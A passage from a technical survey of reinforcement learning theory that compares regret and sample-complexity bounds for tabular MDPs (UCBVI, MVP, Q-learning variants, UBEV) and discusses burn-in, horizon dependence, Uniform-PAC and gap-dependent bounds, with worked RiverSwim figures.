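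The number of combinations is of order HSA, and each episode tests just one. The good state pays for at least H/3 steps, so a policy that misses the right combination loses more than ε if the combination raises the chance by about 6ε/H. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of H²/ε² tries, or H²·log(1/δ)/ε² to be right with probability 1−δ. The learner has to be ready for any of the HSA combinations to be the right one, so it needs that many tries of each. The resulting bound on the average number of episodes is

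H³SA·log(1/δ) / (3456·ε²).

For MDPs the size of the river example, with six-step episodes, ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 140,000 episodes. The rate gave 162 million episodes when its constant and logarithm were left out.

The same trade-off gives a lower bound on regret. With HSA candidates and a prize of order H, regret is at least of order H·√(HSAK) = √(H³SAK). The constant is 1/(48√6), or about 0.0085, and the bound holds for K ≥ HSA. With H = 20 and K = 10,000, expected regret is at least 260 on some MDP with six states and two actions, whereas the rate without the constant gave 31,000.

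In a time-homogeneous task the good action works equally well at every step, so the learner doesn't have to find the right step. Domingues and colleagues therefore remove the waiting state, which divides the number of combinations by H. The bounds fall to √(H²SAK) for regret and SAH²·log(1/δ)/ε² for finding a good policy. Both arguments require episodes long enough for the learner to reach the bottom of the tree. In shorter episodes the learner can't reach all the states, and a quantity that grows exponentially with H replaces S in the bounds.

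### The cost of the first few million episodes

In time-inhomogeneous tasks, UCBVI's regret is at most

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³,

up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound. The second does not grow with K, but it is the larger of the two until K reaches S³AH³, which is UCBVI's burn-in. For the river with H = 20, that is about 3.5 million episodes.

The lower bound is of order min{√(SAH³K), HK} for any K, with no such threshold. HK is the most any learner can lose, and the two expressions are equal at K = SAH, or 240 episodes. Between 240 and 3.5 million episodes, UCBVI's guarantee was worse than the lower bound, and it was unclear which of the two could be improved.

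Later algorithms narrowed the range. UCBMQ has a burn-in of SAH⁵, which is linear in S but too large when episodes are long. MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) originally had a burn-in of S³AH, or 8,640 episodes for the river. This is smaller than UCBMQ's burn-in when S is less than H².

The extra powers of S come from the proofs. UCBVI's proof needs the correction term (P̂ − P)(V̄ − V∗) because P̂ and V̄ depend on the same data. This term is large early in the run, when V̄ is still far from V∗.

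### How MVP removed the burn-in

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, handled this dependence without waiting for V̄ to approach V∗. They analysed a modified version of MVP, which resembles UCBVI but differs in three ways:

- It updates its estimates only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two.
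- For each estimate it uses only the newer half of the visits. After 64 visits, for example, it uses numbers 33 to 64.
- Its bonus depends on the variance, in a form where raising the values at the next step never lowers the value at the current one. Optimism therefore passes back through the episode without the large third term in UCBVI-BF's bonus.

For the proof, we can imagine drawing a list of K next states for each combination of state, action and step before the run begins. Each time the learner tries a combination, it moves to the next state on that list. This does not change the distribution of what it experiences.

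The estimate P̂ for step h uses only the cards for step h, and the values V̄ₕ₊₁ use only cards for later steps. The two would be independent if the learner always used the same cards at the later steps. But the cards at step h affect both where the learner goes afterward and how many cards it turns over later.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fixing a "profile", a record of which batch of cards each estimate uses in each episode. For any one profile chosen in advance, P̂ and V̄ are independent and the standard inequalities apply. The learner's real profile is not known in advance, so the bound has to hold for all possible profiles at once. With UCBVI, which uses new data after every episode, the number of possible records grows exponentially with K. Under the doubling rule, each combination changes batch only about log₂K times. In 10,000 episodes of the river with H = 20, each of the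 240 combinations changes batch at most 14 times, so a profile amounts to a list of at most 3,360 dates. In general there are at most

(4SAHK)^(SAH·log₂K + 1)

profiles.

Covering all the profiles multiplies the squared error by the logarithm of their number, which is about SAH, ignoring further logarithms. This does not worsen the final rate, because a cancellation that earlier proofs had not used offsets the factor added to handle the dependence. Suppose the estimate for each of the SAH combinations has variance v. Bounding each error separately and adding the bounds gives SAH·√v. For a fixed profile, independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about √(SAH·v). Covering all the profiles multiplies this by √(SAH), which again gives SAH·√v.

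With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is then at most of order

min{ √(SAH³K · log⁵(SAHK/δ)), HK }

for every K ≥ 1. The same algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal in about SAH³/ε² episodes for every ε up to H, again up to logarithms. Even with a simulator, no learner can improve on that order of data.

"No burn-in" refers only to powers of S, A and H. The constants and logarithms in the proof are so large that, for the river with H = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first expression falls below HK only after about 50 trillion episodes. Until then, the theorem gives only the trivial bound HK.

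The proof also relies on the task being time-inhomogeneous. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, a learner pools its data across steps, so P̂ and V̄ₕ₊₁ depend on the same samples even for a fixed profile. Zhang and colleagues left the time-homogeneous case open.

### Are longer episodes harder to learn?

The factors of H in these bounds partly reflect the choice of units. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total reward in an episode can reach H, so longer episodes allow more regret. If the total reward in an episode is instead at most 1, and we count episodes rather than steps, the rate for a time-homogeneous task changes from √(H²SAK) to √(SAK), which doesn't depend on H.

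The rate √(SAK) is also minimax for contextual bandits, in which each episode consists of a single choice among A actions in one of S situations. If a learner can reach this rate in an MDP, then a long horizon makes learning no harder in the worst case, at least for large K. A learner can't reach it in time-inhomogeneous tasks, because the lower bound there is still √(HSAK) after rescaling.

The rescaling assumes that no single step gives a reward of more than 1/H. A task may instead give all its reward at once, such as a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that without such assumptions, the required number of episodes grows at least polynomially in H. The known upper bounds were consistent with that. Under the weaker assumption that the total reward is at most 1, the main term in Azar, Osband and Munos's guarantee becomes SAH²/ε² episodes.

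*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose sample complexity grows only as log³H, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The original MVP is computationally efficient and has regret of order √(SAK·log H) + S²A·log H.

Removing the logarithm took longer. The first bound without any H came from Li, Wang and Yang in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but it was of order (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵, exponential in the number of states. In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022), Zhang, Ji and Du reduced it to a polynomial, with a regret of order √(S⁹A³K). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reached

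√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ. The first term is optimal, and H appears nowhere.

### Values that can only fall

One of the two places where log H used to enter the proofs was the sum of 1/N over all visits to a state-action pair, where N is the number of visits so far. This sum grows like the logarithm of the total number of visits, which includes a log H term because a learner can visit the same pair H times in one episode. Zhang, Ji and Du had already solved this by having the learner gather enough data early on that later visits could multiply the count only by a factor independent of H.

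The number of value functions also affects the bound. Even in a time-homogeneous task, V∗ depends on the number of steps left, so the same estimated transition probabilities have to give accurate averages for H different lists of values. Guaranteeing accuracy for all H lists adds a factor of log H to the squared error. UCRL2 guarantees it for every possible list, which adds a factor of S instead.

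Zhou and colleagues used the fact that the H lists are closely related. Each state's value can only fall or stay the same as the episode runs out, because rewards are never negative. With 12 steps left, for example, the learner could follow the 11-step plan, and the last step could not lower its total reward.

If we round every value down to a multiple of a small number η, each state's rounded value lies between 0 and 1 and never rises, so it can change at most 1/η times. The values of all S states together can change at most S/η times, so there are at most 1 + S/η different lists. The algorithm uses η = 1/S², which gives at most 217 lists for the river, however long an episode lasts.

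Rounding alone is not accurate enough, because it can add variance. Suppose the next state is worth 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.001. Rounding down to multiples of 0.1 changes these values to 0.4 and 0.5, which raises the standard deviation to 0.05.

Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values far from the average and treat those close to it separately. This raises the number of lists to at most 4S/η², still independent of H. The values near the average contribute only small deviations, but these could add up over a long episode. Zhou and colleagues limit them by showing that the total movement of the value along an episode, meaning the sum of the absolute differences between each new value and its expected value, averages at most 2S. This again follows because values can only fall.

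The algorithm also reserves a small part at the end of its planning horizon. If the learner reaches a state-action pair it has hardly tried, it stops following its plan and uses the remaining steps to explore. For the river with K = 10,000, the reserved part is about 1/22,000 of an episode, so the method is designed for extremely long tasks.

The burn-in term, S⁸A³, is about 13 million for the river. Since regret is at most 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative for the first 13 million episodes. The optimal term dominates only once K exceeds S¹⁵A⁵, or about 15 trillion. Even if an episode lasts a million steps, the bound falls below that of the original MVP only after about two trillion episodes, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms. The new result therefore matters more for theory than for choosing an algorithm.

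Zhou and colleagues consider the burn-in the main open question. Removing it would show that learning in a time-homogeneous MDP is no harder, in the minimax sense, than learning in a contextual bandit. Proving that a burn-in of order S^(1+α)·A is unavoidable for some α > 0 would show that the two problems differ when data are scarce.

### Learners that keep no model

Model-free learners, such as Delayed Q-learning, need much less memory than UCBVI and MVP. In a time-inhomogeneous task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a model-free learner stores 200,000 values instead of up to 200 million transition probabilities.

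The standard example is the optimistic version of Q-learning that Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018). On its n-th visit to a state and action at step h, the learner moves its estimate towards what it has just seen:

Q ← (1 − ηₙ)·Q + ηₙ·(r + V(s′) + bonus), with ηₙ = (H+1)/(H+n).

In this formula ηₙ is the learning rate, and the bonus is of order √(H³/n).

The more obvious rate, ηₙ = 1/n, makes Q a plain average of everything the learner has seen at that pair. But early observations contain early estimates V(s′), which are far too high, and a plain average takes a long time to dilute them. With Jin and colleagues' rate and H = 20, the first 500 of 1,000 visits have a combined weight of less than one in a million. Chen and colleagues show that, with this rate, an error at one step grows by a factor of only 1 + 1/H as it passes back to the step before,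 the same factor as in UCBVI's proof.

However, the learner discards most of its data. Its estimate is about as accurate as an average over n/H visits, so the bonus must be √H times larger. The regret is of order √(SAH⁵K), compared with √(SAH⁴K) for UCBVI with its simple bonus. A bonus based on Bernstein's inequality reduces the regret to √(SAH⁴K) for large K, which is still a factor of √H above the optimum.

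Later model-free algorithms removed the remaining √H factor through variance reduction. The learner keeps a reference estimate of the values, averages it over all its data, and uses only recent data to estimate the difference between the current and reference values. Once the reference is accurate, this difference is small and can be estimated from few samples. Until then, the method has little advantage, and this burn-in period is very long.

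| Algorithm | Stores a model | Regret, up to logarithms | Burn-in for the optimal rate | Burn-in for the river, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | yes | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 3.5 million |
| MVP, original | yes | √(SAH³K) + S²AH² | S³AH | 8,640 |
| MVP, modified | yes | √(SAH³K) | none | none |
| Optimistic Q-learning | no | √(SAH⁵K) | never reaches it | never reaches it |
| UCB-Adv | no | √(SAH³K) + S²A^(3/2)·H^(33/4)·K^(1/4) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁴¹ |
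| Q-EarlySettled-Adv | no | √(SAH³K) + SAH⁶ | SAH⁹ | 6 trillion |

In a November 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues report that no known model-free method reaches the minimax rate for every number of episodes, but that model-based methods do, whether the learner explores for itself, has a simulator, or works from a fixed set of past data. They consider it an important open question whether a model-free method can match this and still use less memory.

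## Does low regret imply a PAC guarantee, or the reverse?

A learner with low regret can always supply a good policy, and in the worst case it needs no more data than a learner designed to find one. But low regret does not limit how many mistakes the learner makes if it runs forever. A PAC guarantee for a single ε, in turn, gives a weaker regret bound or none. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) works out these relationships for episodic tasks and proposes a criterion, Uniform-PAC, that implies both kinds of guarantee.

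### From regret to a good policy

Suppose a learner has played K episodes with a total regret of R. If we draw one of its K policies at random, that policy is on average R/K worse than optimal. With R = 500 and K = 10,000, the average loss is 0.05. We can't say the same of the last policy, because a regret bound limits only the sum of the losses, and the last episode may be one of the bad ones.

Chen and colleagues apply this to the optimal regret for time-inhomogeneous tasks, √(SAH³K). The average loss is

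√(SAH³K) / K = √(SAH³/K),

which falls to ε once K reaches SAH³/ε². This is also the best possible rate for finding a policy. The argument requires every episode to start from the same state or the same distribution of states, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* points out. Otherwise a policy that did well in practice might do badly from the next starting state.

A burn-in term in the regret becomes an extra term in the number of episodes. For example, UCBVI's regret of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ becomes SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes. The extra term matters only when ε is large, so a user who wants a very accurate policy has to collect enough data to get past the burn-in anyway. The table uses the conversions listed by Zhang and colleagues. Its last column is for the six-state river with H = 20, where values lie between 0 and 20.

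| Algorithm | Episodes needed, up to logarithms | Optimal rate applies for ε below | River, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε | 1/S | 0.17 |
| MVP, original | SAH³/ε² + S²AH²/ε | H/S | 3.3 |
| UCBMQ | SAH³/ε² + SAH⁴/ε | 1/H | 0.05 |
| Q-EarlySettled-Adv | SAH³/ε² + SAH⁶/ε | 1/H³ | 0.000125 |
| MVP, modified | SAH³/ε² | any ε | any ε |

### From an average to a high probability

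An average loss of ε is a weaker guarantee than a loss of at most ε with probability 1−δ. The randomly drawn policy might be optimal 95% of the time and lose 20ε the other 5%, for an average loss of ε.

Markov's inequality turns a bound on average loss into a PAC guarantee, but the learner needs more episodes. A nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so the drawn policy, whose average loss is R/K, loses at most 3R/K with probability at least 2/3. To get a loss of at most ε with probability 1−δ, the learner has to bring R/K down to εδ. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) point out in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* that this multiplies the number of episodes by 1/δ². For the river with six-step episodes, ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.05, the worst-case rate rises from 162 million episodes to 65 billion.

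Testing several candidates takes far fewer episodes. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the learner's policies lose at most 2R/K. If we draw six of them at random, the chance that all six are worse than this is at most 1 in 64. We can then run each candidate for more episodes and keep the one with the highest average reward. Each test takes on the order of H²/ε² episodes, which is small compared with SAH³/ε². The number of candidates and the length of each test both grow like log(1/δ), so the total number of test episodes grows only like log²(1/δ). This assumes that the regret bound holds with high probability.

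Some learners instead use a stopping rule. BPI-UCRL, which Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse, explores much like UCBVI with its simple bonus. It also computes pessimistic values by subtracting the bonus. It stops when the optimistic and pessimistic values of the starting state differ by at most ε, and returns the policy that is best under the pessimistic values. The optimal value and the returned policy's value both lie between those two values, so the loss is at most ε.

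Such a stopping rule is necessary when a regret bound depends on unknown features of the environment, such as the gap between the best and second-best actions. The learner can't compute the bound, so it doesn't know when its average loss has fallen far enough. Tirinzoni and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has many optimal actions. With a million states, ten actions, 21 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one learner's average loss falls below εδ within about 3.5 million episodes, according to their formulas. Any learner with a policy-output guarantee needs at least 100 million on average. The low-regret learner is already playing well, but it has not ruled out similar environments in which an action it has hardly tried is better.

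### From a PAC guarantee to regret

A policy-output guarantee does not limit regret because it does not cover the reward lost while practising, as Zhou and colleagues note. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* describes how we can still use such a guarantee to build a learner with sublinear regret. The learner practises until the guarantee applies, then plays the returned policy for the rest of the run.

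If practice takes C/ε² episodes and each costs at most H, the total regret over K episodes is at most about

HC/ε² + εK.

A smaller ε lengthens practice but reduces the regret in each later episode. The best balance sets ε proportional to K^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order K^(2/3), well above √K. Delayed Q-learning's dependence on 1/ε⁴ gives K^(4/5), higher still. The learner also has to know K in advance to choose ε.

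A limit on the number of mistakes has the same weakness. In an episodic task, a mistake is an episode whose policy loses more than ε. Dann and colleagues show that a limit of order 1/ε² for one ε implies, at best, a regret bound of order K^(2/3) over K episodes, and only for K near 1/ε³. For larger K, regret can grow in proportion to K.

In the river example, a swimmer who starts in the first state and always goes left loses about 0.005 per six-step episode compared with the optimal policy. With ε = 0.006, none of these episodes counts as a mistake, but after a million of them the swimmer's regret is about 5,000.

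Many PAC algorithms stop improving in this way. R-MAX, for example, stops updating a state-action pair after m tries. Since m depends on ε, a user who later wants a more accurate policy has to start again with a smaller ε.

### Low regret with endless mistakes

Now suppose the swimmer follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it always goes left. Over K episodes it does this about √K times and loses 0.005 each time, so its regret is about 0.005√K, or 5 after a million episodes. With ε = 0.004, every episode spent going left counts as a mistake because its loss exceeds ε. The swimmer makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million episodes and 10,000 in the first 100 million, and the count grows without limit.

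In a run of a fixed number of episodes K, a total regret of R limits the number of mistakes, because at most R/ε episodes can each lose more than ε. But R grows with K, so this limit does too.

UCBVI and UCRL2 can behave like this swimmer when they run indefinitely. Their confidence bounds have a width of order √(log k/n), where k is the total number of episodes or steps so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried a given action in a given state. If the learner stops taking an action after 100 tries, √(log k/n) still rises from 0.26 at k = 1,000 to 0.46 at k = 1 billion. Eventually the bonus makes the action look best again, and the learner goes back to it.

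Dann and colleagues prove that a learner with sublinear expected regret cannot have a finite limit on its mistakes. They use two environments, each with one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in both environments. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 in one environment and 0.60 in the other. Where the second action is worse, a learner with a finite limit on mistakes must eventually stop trying it, say after ten tries. Where it is better, the same ten results are still at least 0.8¹⁰ times as likely, or about one ninth. The learner therefore has some chance of abandoning the better action and losing 0.05 in every later episode. Even a small chance of this makes expected regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K.

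A high-probability regret bound avoids this conflict because it allows the learner to fail completely with probability δ.

### One bound for every ε

Let N_ε be the number of episodes, over an endless run, in which the learner's policy loses more than ε. A learner is **Uniform-PAC** if, with probability at least 1−δ,

N_ε ≤ F(ε,δ) for every ε > 0 at once,

where F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Unlike an ordinary PAC learner, a Uniform-PAC learner receives no ε, and a single run has to satisfy the bound at every level of accuracy. Its loss must converge to zero, because it exceeds any given ε only finitely often.

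Regret follows by integration. An episode with a loss of 0.3 counts as a mistake for every ε from 0 up to 0.3, so integrating over ε recovers its loss exactly. Doing this for all K episodes gives the regret. At each ε, at most F(ε,δ) of those episodes can be mistakes, and never more than K, so

Regret(K) ≤ ∫ min{K, F(ε,δ)} dε, with ε running from 0 to H.

If F = C/ε², the minimum of K and F is K below ε = √(C/K), and this part of the integral is √(CK). Above that point, the integral of C/ε² is also at most √(CK), so the regret is at most 2√(CK). With C = 100 and K = 10,000, the two parts meet at ε = 0.1 and the bound is 2,000. If C is of order SAH³, the bound has the optimal rate for regret. An ordinary PAC guarantee gives the value of F at only one ε, so it can't limit the integral.

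### How UBEV meets the criterion

Dann and colleagues' algorithm UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value") plans like UCBVI with a simple bonus. The main difference is the width of its confidence bounds,

φ = √( (2·ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ), for n ≥ 3.

The bonus for an action is the sum of φ, which covers the unknown reward, and φ times the number of steps left, which covers the unknown value of the next state. It depends on n, the number of times the learner has tried the action, but not on the number of episodes, so it stays the same while the learner avoids that action.

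The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean over an endless sequence. An interval of width c/√n, with c fixed, contains the mean with high probability at any one n, but eventually misses it at some n. Adding a ln ln n term makes the interval contain the mean at every n, with high probability. Between a thousand and a billion tries, ln ln n rises from 1.9 to 3.0, while ln n rises from 6.9 to 20.7.

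With probability at least 1−δ, all of UBEV's confidence intervals hold throughout the run. This event doesn't depend on ε, so one proof covers every ε. For any ε, the state–action pairs that a policy rarely visits contribute little to its loss. A loss above ε must therefore come mostly from pairs that the policy is fairly likely to visit but that UBEV has too little data on. Each episode with such a loss tends to add data on those pairs, so only finitely many of these episodes can occur.

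For ε below 1/(S²A), which is 0.014 in the river, UBEV makes at most about SAH⁴/ε² mistakes. Its regret is of order H²√(SAK) + H²S³A². The leading terms exceed the optimal rates by factors of H and √H, respectively.

The narrower intervals also helped in Dann and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated MDPs with up to 200 states, where UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed mainly in using log k. MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and another PAC algorithm, UCFH, would not have updated their policies once in ten million episodes, even with five states. To get any results from these algorithms, Dann and colleagues had to shorten the algorithms' waiting periods by factors of a thousand to a million, which voids the PAC guarantees.

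### Beyond Uniform-PAC

Later work extended the criterion to tasks with too many states for a table. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers learners that describe states and actions by a list of features. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers more general models and measures their complexity by how long new observations can keep surprising the learner. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a bound of order d²H⁶/ε² for tasks with d features and deterministic transitions, but the bound counts only losses that exceed ε plus a fixed amount.

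Uniform-PAC limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. If F = 100/ε², the learner may have a loss of 1 in as many as 100 episodes, all of them after the first million. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed a limit on the loss in each episode k, which at best shrinks like 1/√k. Adding up these limits over K episodes gives a regret bound of order √K. The limit also falls below ε after about 1/ε² episodes, so the learner is Uniform-PAC too.

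Liu and colleagues prove that optimistic bandit algorithms can't achieve this rate, including one that is close to optimal under Uniform-PAC. An optimistic learner may return to a poor action very late, once the estimate for the best action has settled below the poor action's optimistic value. Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data rule it out can achieve the rate. For finite episodic MDPs, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that discards policies instead.

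According to *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), this stronger criterion has the same disadvantages as Uniform-PAC. One disadvantage, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that no learner can meet the criterion and also have sublinear expected regret for every K.

### Choosing a guarantee

Regret is a suitable measure when performance during learning matters. A website choosing advertisements loses clicks with every poor choice, and its owner cares about the total. In medicine the total can mislead, because a few severe complications and many mild side effects may add up to the same regret. Dann and colleagues use this example to argue for counting mistakes at every level of severity.

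A policy-output guarantee suits a learner that trains in a simulator, where losses waste only computing time. In a clinical trial, the quality of today's treatment also matters to each patient. Steier recommends policy certificates for such cases. A certificate is an upper limit on the current policy's loss, calculated from the data so far, and the user deploys the policy only once that limit is low enough.

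## Do worst-case bounds describe how learners behave?

Worst-case bounds mostly do not describe how learners behave. Even in tasks as small as the river, they are consistent with any behavior for millions or billions of steps, and an algorithm with a better bound often does worse in experiments. Bounds that account for the particular environment describe behavior better, but they also have large gaps.

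### When a bound becomes informative

A regret bound is informative only once it falls below T, the most a learner can lose in T steps. We can calculate when this happens for any theorem with explicit constants.

For UCRL2, take S = 6, A = 2, δ = 0.05 and D = 20, which describes a slightly slower river than the one above. Then 34·DS is 4,080, and the bound falls below T when

T > 4,080² · 2 · ln(T/0.05).

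The two sides are equal at about 780 million steps. Until then, a learner could earn nothing and still satisfy the theorem. Jaksch and colleagues also give a formula for the number of steps needed to guarantee a given average loss. For a loss of 0.1 per step, it gives about 190 billion steps.

For R-MAX with S = 6, A = 2, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the limit on mistakes is

S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) = 72 / (0.001 × 0.05⁶) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹²,

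before constants and logarithms. The optimal rate, SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), gives 9.6 million for the same task, so nearly all of the larger figure comes from R-MAX and its analysis.

This UCBVI example uses S = 5, A = 2, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, with the tightened constants of Drago and colleagues. The bound for the variance-based bonus has a large burn-in term, so it becomes useful later than the bound for the simple bonus, as in the six-state river.

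| Algorithm | Task | Bound becomes informative after |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | S = 5, A = 2, H = 10 | 710 million steps |
| UCRL2 | S = 6, A = 2, D = 20 | 780 million steps |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | S = 5, A = 2, H = 10 | 11 billion steps |
| R-MAX | S = 6, A = 2, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 | 4.6 trillion steps, without constants and logarithms |

Large constants can also slow down the algorithm itself, because many of them appear in its bonus. MORE-UCBVI, the first algorithm to reach the minimax rate without extra logarithms, uses a bonus of at least

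4,096·H²SL/n, with L = ln(10HS²AK⁴).

In the six-state river with ten-step episodes, this exceeds 10, the largest possible value, until the learner has tried an action in the same state at the same step more than 18 million times. It can do so only once per episode, so its data have no effect on its choices for at least 18 million episodes. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect they could be much smaller.

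### What happens in experiments

Drago and colleagues compared UCBVI with MVP, whose regret is in theory optimal for every number of episodes. They first used random MDPs with three states, three actions and episodes of five or ten steps, running each experiment for 100,000 or a million episodes and averaging over ten runs. UCBVI with the variance-based bonus did far better than the other algorithms. The regret of MVP and of UCBVI with the simple bonus began to level off only in the million-episode runs.

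For the ten-step tasks, the theorem's bound for UCBVI with the tightened variance-based bonus is still about 290 times the largest possible loss after a million episodes, with δ = 0.05.

The second test was a five-state RiverSwim with ten-step episodes and four runs. The two actions in the first state differed in value by only about 0.1. Regret levelled off for both versions of UCBVI, but MVP's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes when the experiment ended. Drago and colleagues attribute MVP's weaker performance to its larger constants.

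MVP's theorem allows for such slow learning, so this does not contradict it. Drago and colleagues also altered MVP to make the comparison fairer, pooling its data across the steps of an episode and removing the part of its bonus that covers unknown rewards. Pooling gives each estimate more data, but the proof of optimality does not cover the pooled version.

Small changes to a bonus can reduce regret by more than they reduce the bound. Tightening UCBVI's variance-based bonus reduced the leading term of its regret bound by a factor of 1.25 and its measured regret in the river environment by a factor of 1.87.

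Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to whether posterior sampling or bonus-based optimism performs better. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) notes that posterior-sampling methods tend to outperform bonus-based ones in practice. One of them, RLSVI, does so even though its worst-case bound grows faster than the optimal rate as the number of states increases.

That advantage is not universal. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) tests learners on a replacement problem with 18 levels of wear, where the agent chooses at each step whether to keep or replace. In runs of a million steps, for which the worst-case bound was uninformative, neither UCRL2 nor the posterior-sampling algorithm PSRL learned to replace early. After the first 10,000 steps, UCRL2's regret grew by 0.0001323 per step, almost exactly the rate for a policy that waits until replacement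 is forced.

### Regret that depends on the gaps

Most environments are easier than the hardest MDP of their size, often because the best action is clearly better than the others. The gap of an action is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

Δₕ(s,a) = Vₕ∗(s) − Qₕ∗(s,a).

A policy's total loss is exactly the sum of the gaps for every state, step and action, each weighted by the chance that the policy reaches that state at that step and takes that action. If a learner loses Δ each time it tries a bad action and needs about 1/Δ² tries to recognise it as bad, it loses about 1/Δ in total on that action. The loss then grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

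Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved such a bound for StrongEuler, an optimistic algorithm for time-homogeneous tasks. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

Σ H³/Δ(s,a) + H³·Z/Δ_min + H⁴SA·max(S,H).

The sum covers the state-action pairs that are never optimal, and Δ(s,a) is a pair's smallest gap across all steps. Z is the number of pairs that are optimal at some step, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap across all pairs and steps.

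The proof is difficult because overestimating the value of later states can lead an optimistic learner to choose a bad action. Simchowitz and Jamieson show that either the overestimate at the current step is at least about Δ/(4H), or later overestimates caused the choice. In the second case, the proof attributes the loss to those later steps, which increases the total by a factor of only about 1 + 1/H per step, as in UCBVI's proof.

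The proof can therefore ignore the current overestimate once it falls below Δ/(4H). After n tries, the overestimate is about √(vL/n), where v is the variance of the next state's value and L is a logarithm. It reaches the threshold after 16H²vL/Δ² tries, and the overestimates up to that point sum to about 8HvL/Δ. Since v is at most H², this sum is at most on the order of H³/Δ, ignoring the logarithm.

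This bound is weak on the river. In six-step episodes, the smallest positive gap is 0.000475. It occurs, for example, in the second state with two steps left, where the learner can earn at most one reward of 0.0005. Eleven of the 12 state-action pairs are optimal at some step, so the bound's second term is about 5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The minimax rate √(H²SAK) is smaller than that until about 58 billion episodes.

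Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that optimistic algorithms of the usual kind can't avoid a regret term of order S/Δ_min, where S is the number of states and Δ_min is the smallest gap. They construct a two-step task in which one state has a tiny gap and every other state has a gap of at least 1/2. With 100 states and a smallest gap of 0.0001, the sum of the inverse gaps is about 10,000, but an optimistic learner explores far more than it needs to and has regret on the order of a million.

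### How easy can one environment be?

Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, asked how much regret is unavoidable in a given environment, rather than in the worst one with the same gaps. They get their lower bound by solving an optimisation problem for the division of exploration among states and actions that incurs the least regret while still letting the learner rule out every rival MDP. A rival MDP looks identical to the true one while the learner plays optimally, but has different optimal policies.

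The exploration plan must also be possible in the environment, since a learner has to reach a state before it can test an action there. In a binary tree with ten levels, 1,023 states and two actions, this constraint raises the lower bound from 20/Δ_min to at least 2,046/Δ_min, leaving out a common factor.

A second example shows that the smallest gap can be irrelevant. One leaf on the left of the tree gives a small reward and one on the right gives a reward at least twice as large. Once the learner knows all the rewards to within half of the larger one, it can abandon the left side without finding the best action there. What matters is the smallest policy gap Γ_min, the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that UCBVI with its simple bonus has an expected regret of at most about

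(4H⁴SA / Γ_min) · log(4SAHK²),

ignoring terms that matter less as K grows. This is a large improvement for the tree but not for the river. The second-best policy in the six-step river makes a mistake only in a situation that arises in 0.7% of episodes, so Γ_min is about 0.0000046, a hundred times smaller than the smallest action gap.

The instance-dependent lower bound also applies only as the number of steps goes to infinity. In one version of the replacement problem, a fixed policy that learns nothing has less regret than the bound for the first 4.1 million steps, so regret below the bound does not show that a learner has learned anything.

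Tirinzoni and colleagues left open how to design an algorithm that matches their bound. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) works towards this goal by giving posterior sampling a separate exploration policy, and uses the six-state RiverSwim as one of its tests.

### Regret that depends on the variance

An environment can also be easy because little in it is random. For their modified MVP, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of

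√(SAHK·var) + SAH², up to logarithms,

where var measures the total variance of the next state's value over an episode. It is at most of order H², which gives back the minimax rate. In a nearly deterministic environment, the first term almost disappears.

Zhang and colleagues show that the second term is unavoidable. In the six-step river, that term is 432, while a learner can lose at most 0.0080 per episode. Even with no randomness, the bound would be uninformative for about the first 54,000 episodes, because it would exceed the most a learner could lose in total.

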